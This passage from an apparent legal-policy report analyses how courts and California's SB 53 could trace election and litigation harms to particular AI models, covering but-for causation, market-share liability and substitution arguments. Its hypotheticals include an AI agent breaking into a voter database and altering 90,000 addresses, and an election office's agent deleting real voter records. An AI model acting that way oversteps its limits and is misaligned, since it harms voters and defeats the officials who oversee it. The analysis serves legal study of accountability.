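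The report recommended $500 for each voter under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, with both amounts tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge accepted the total of $7,500 each, according to The Center Square. Kramer never appeared in the civil case, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true without testing them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he has refused to pay either the $22,500 total or the FCC's fine. Two of the calling companies settled and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters.

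No one in these cases had to prove that any voter stayed home. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the civil suit, so the court did not have to decide how far the maker of an AI tool is responsible for a customer's deception. Plaintiffs suing a developer on a claim that required actual damage to the election would need evidence that none of these cases produced.

### How courts decide what caused a harm

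Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that it probably would not have. The voter-roll case easily meets this test on its stated facts, because without the agent's break-in the lists would have been right and the eleven counties would have voted on time. In the persuasion case, a plaintiff who claimed that the personas changed the winner would have to show that they probably switched more than 1,500 votes.

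The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough by itself. Suppose a candidate would have won by 3,000 votes, but two unconnected persona operations each switch 2,000 votes to the opponent. Neither operation is a but-for cause of the opponent's win, because the other would have changed the winner by itself.

In such cases, courts can ask whether each cause was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, but cases like this one are an exception. Both persona operations would probably qualify, though plaintiffs would still have to prove that the operations switched votes.

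SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase resembles the substantial-factor test. In AGORA's copy of the law, it applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A developer might therefore materially contribute to a harm by storing a model carelessly, even if a thief later ran it. That reading would require proof of which model caused the harm, but perhaps not of who was using it at the time.

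### One false citation and several possible models

Statistics can show that AI caused many harms without showing that one company's model caused a particular harm. Suppose judges in one state used to find 100 citations to nonexistent precedents a year, all from human error, and find 300 once chatbots are common. If people still make the original 100 errors and nothing else has changed, AI accounts for 200 of the 300, so the chance that AI caused any given one is 2/3.

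If AI produces two-thirds of false citations, and one model supplies 40% of AI-drafted filings and invents precedents at the same rate as the others, the chance that it caused any given false citation is 40% of two-thirds, or about 27%. That is well below the civil standard of more likely than not. On these figures alone, the model would need to supply more than 75% of AI-drafted filings to meet that standard. If it supplied 40% but had twice the other models' error rate, it would produce 57% of AI's false citations, and the chance that it caused any given false citation would still be only 38%.

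Evidence about a specific incident can quickly change whether the harm can be traced to a particular model. If a tenant's chat history with a model contains the same invented case that appears in the tenant's motion, that model almost certainly supplied it, whatever its market share.

If there is a 27% chance that the model produced any one of the 300 citations, it produced roughly 80 of them. A state suing over the total cost of checking citations could therefore have good evidence that the model contributed, even if no single landlord who paid a lawyer to look for a fake case has good evidence that the model was to blame. It is unclear under SB 53 whether 80 out of 300 is "material".

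California courts have dealt before with products whose maker could not be identified. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman blamed her tumor on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and decades later nobody could say whose pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let the woman sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

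This rule would spread the cost of false citations among developers. If a court found that AI had caused $30 million of wasted legal fees, a developer with 40% of the market would owe $12 million. But the comparison with DES has serious weaknesses. The makers of DES sold essentially the same drug, while models invent precedents at different rates, so dividing damages by market share could overcharge the most careful developer. DES records had also disappeared, whereas a court can often order a litigant to hand over a chat history. And lawyers who file briefs without checking them are responsible for the result, unlike patients who take a prescribed drug.

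### If another model would have done the same

A developer can accept that its model wrote the 200,000 constituent letters and still argue that the model made no difference, because the trade association would have used a rival's model if this one had refused. This is a good argument under a strict but-for test, since the legislators would have received much the same letters anyway.

The argument that another model could have been used instead is stronger for some tasks than for others. Many models can easily write a plausible letter, and in the British persuasion experiments a small open model became at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The argument is probably weaker in the voter-roll case, because fewer models can break into a protected database unaided. A substitute may also cost more, take longer or carry a greater risk of discovery. If the trade association had needed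 three more weeks to set up another model and the vote was ten days away, the developer's refusal would have mattered a great deal.

Suppose five companies offer models that can write the letters, and no other tool can. Each company can truthfully argue that any of the other four models would have worked just as well. If that argument were accepted, all five would escape responsibility for a harm that could not have happened if they had all refused. A court could avoid this result by asking what the model did rather than what a rival's model might have done. A regulator deciding which safeguards to require could ask what would happen if every comparable developer adopted them.

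SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information allows a narrow form of the substitution argument. The information must be available "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a library book or a public website, but not to a rival's model or a free open-weight one, which would normally be foundation models too. The exclusion also covers only information, not actions such as breaking into a database or holding 120,000 persuasive conversations with voters, even if public sources explain how to do them.

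The developer could still raise its rivals' models when arguing about the phrase "materially contribute". Reading the phrase to allow this would make the limit on the exclusion rather pointless, because the developer could then make the comparison that the legislature left out. That is a reason for a court to reject the argument, but the text does not settle the question.

### Which of the test cases could be traced

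The table ranks the cases from most to least traceable, assuming that each user relied on a commercial service that keeps logs and that investigators can get a court order.

| Case | Which model | Who used it | Effect on people or procedure | Whether the failure followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter-roll | Strong: agent logs and traces in the database | Strong: the volunteer's account | Strong: 90,000 altered addresses | Strong: officials postponed voting because of the lists |
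| Court-filings | Mixed: it needs hundreds of separate chat histories | Strong: litigants put their names on filings | Strong for false citations | Mixed: other causes also lengthen delays |
| Constituent-letters | Strong once investigators find the sender | Mixed: the association hides behind false names | Mixed: the letters exist, but legislators may misremember what moved them | Weak: the bill might have failed anyway |
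| Persuasion | Mixed: short posts, possibly from several models | Mixed: fake accounts conceal the consultancy | Weak: nobody can observe how each voter's mind changed | Weak: the ballot is secret |

The harm in the court-filings case is easier to trace than the harm from the constituent letters because courts keep detailed records and can be compared with courts that received fewer AI-drafted filings. A legislature votes on a bill once, so no similar comparison is possible. Its members might say the letters changed their minds, but a member who regrets the vote has an obvious reason to blame the letters.

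If the users had run open-weight models on private computers, the harm in the constituent-letters and persuasion cases would be much harder to trace to a particular model. The voter-roll case would be less affected, because the volunteer's computer might hold a record of the agent's actions. But the model's developer would have no logs and might learn of the break-in from the news.

### Duties that need no attribution

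Many legal duties apply whether or not anyone can trace a harm to a particular model. SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and risk assessments before anything goes wrong, and its ban on misleading statements applies to what a company said, regardless of what its model later did. Europe's duty to assess systemic risks also doesn't depend on tracing a harm.

Marking rules require attribution even less. An image generator breaks such a rule with its first unmarked picture, even if nobody sees it. Rules for senders can also apply without tracing the harm to a model. The telephone law in the New Hampshire case bans calls to homes that use prerecorded or artificial voices without consent, with some exceptions, and a voter can collect $500 without identifying the software. A similar rule could penalize sending a legislator letters from invented constituents, whether a model or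 a person wrote them.

Incident reporting requires some attribution, but not every step from the model to the final harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to know that its own frontier model was involved and, for most kinds of incident, that this led to an injury or another qualifying harm. For a reporting rule on invented people, the developer would need to know only that its model was involved. Officials could find out later whether the false letters changed a vote.

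Public bodies that use AI can make harm easier to trace by keeping records of the models they use. Caputo proposes that federal agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the purpose, testing, monitoring and version of each AI system used in an official action. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, so this would require considerable paperwork. But if a state election office kept such a record and its AI agent deleted the records of 90,000 real voters while removing duplicates, investigators would at least know which version of which model to examine.
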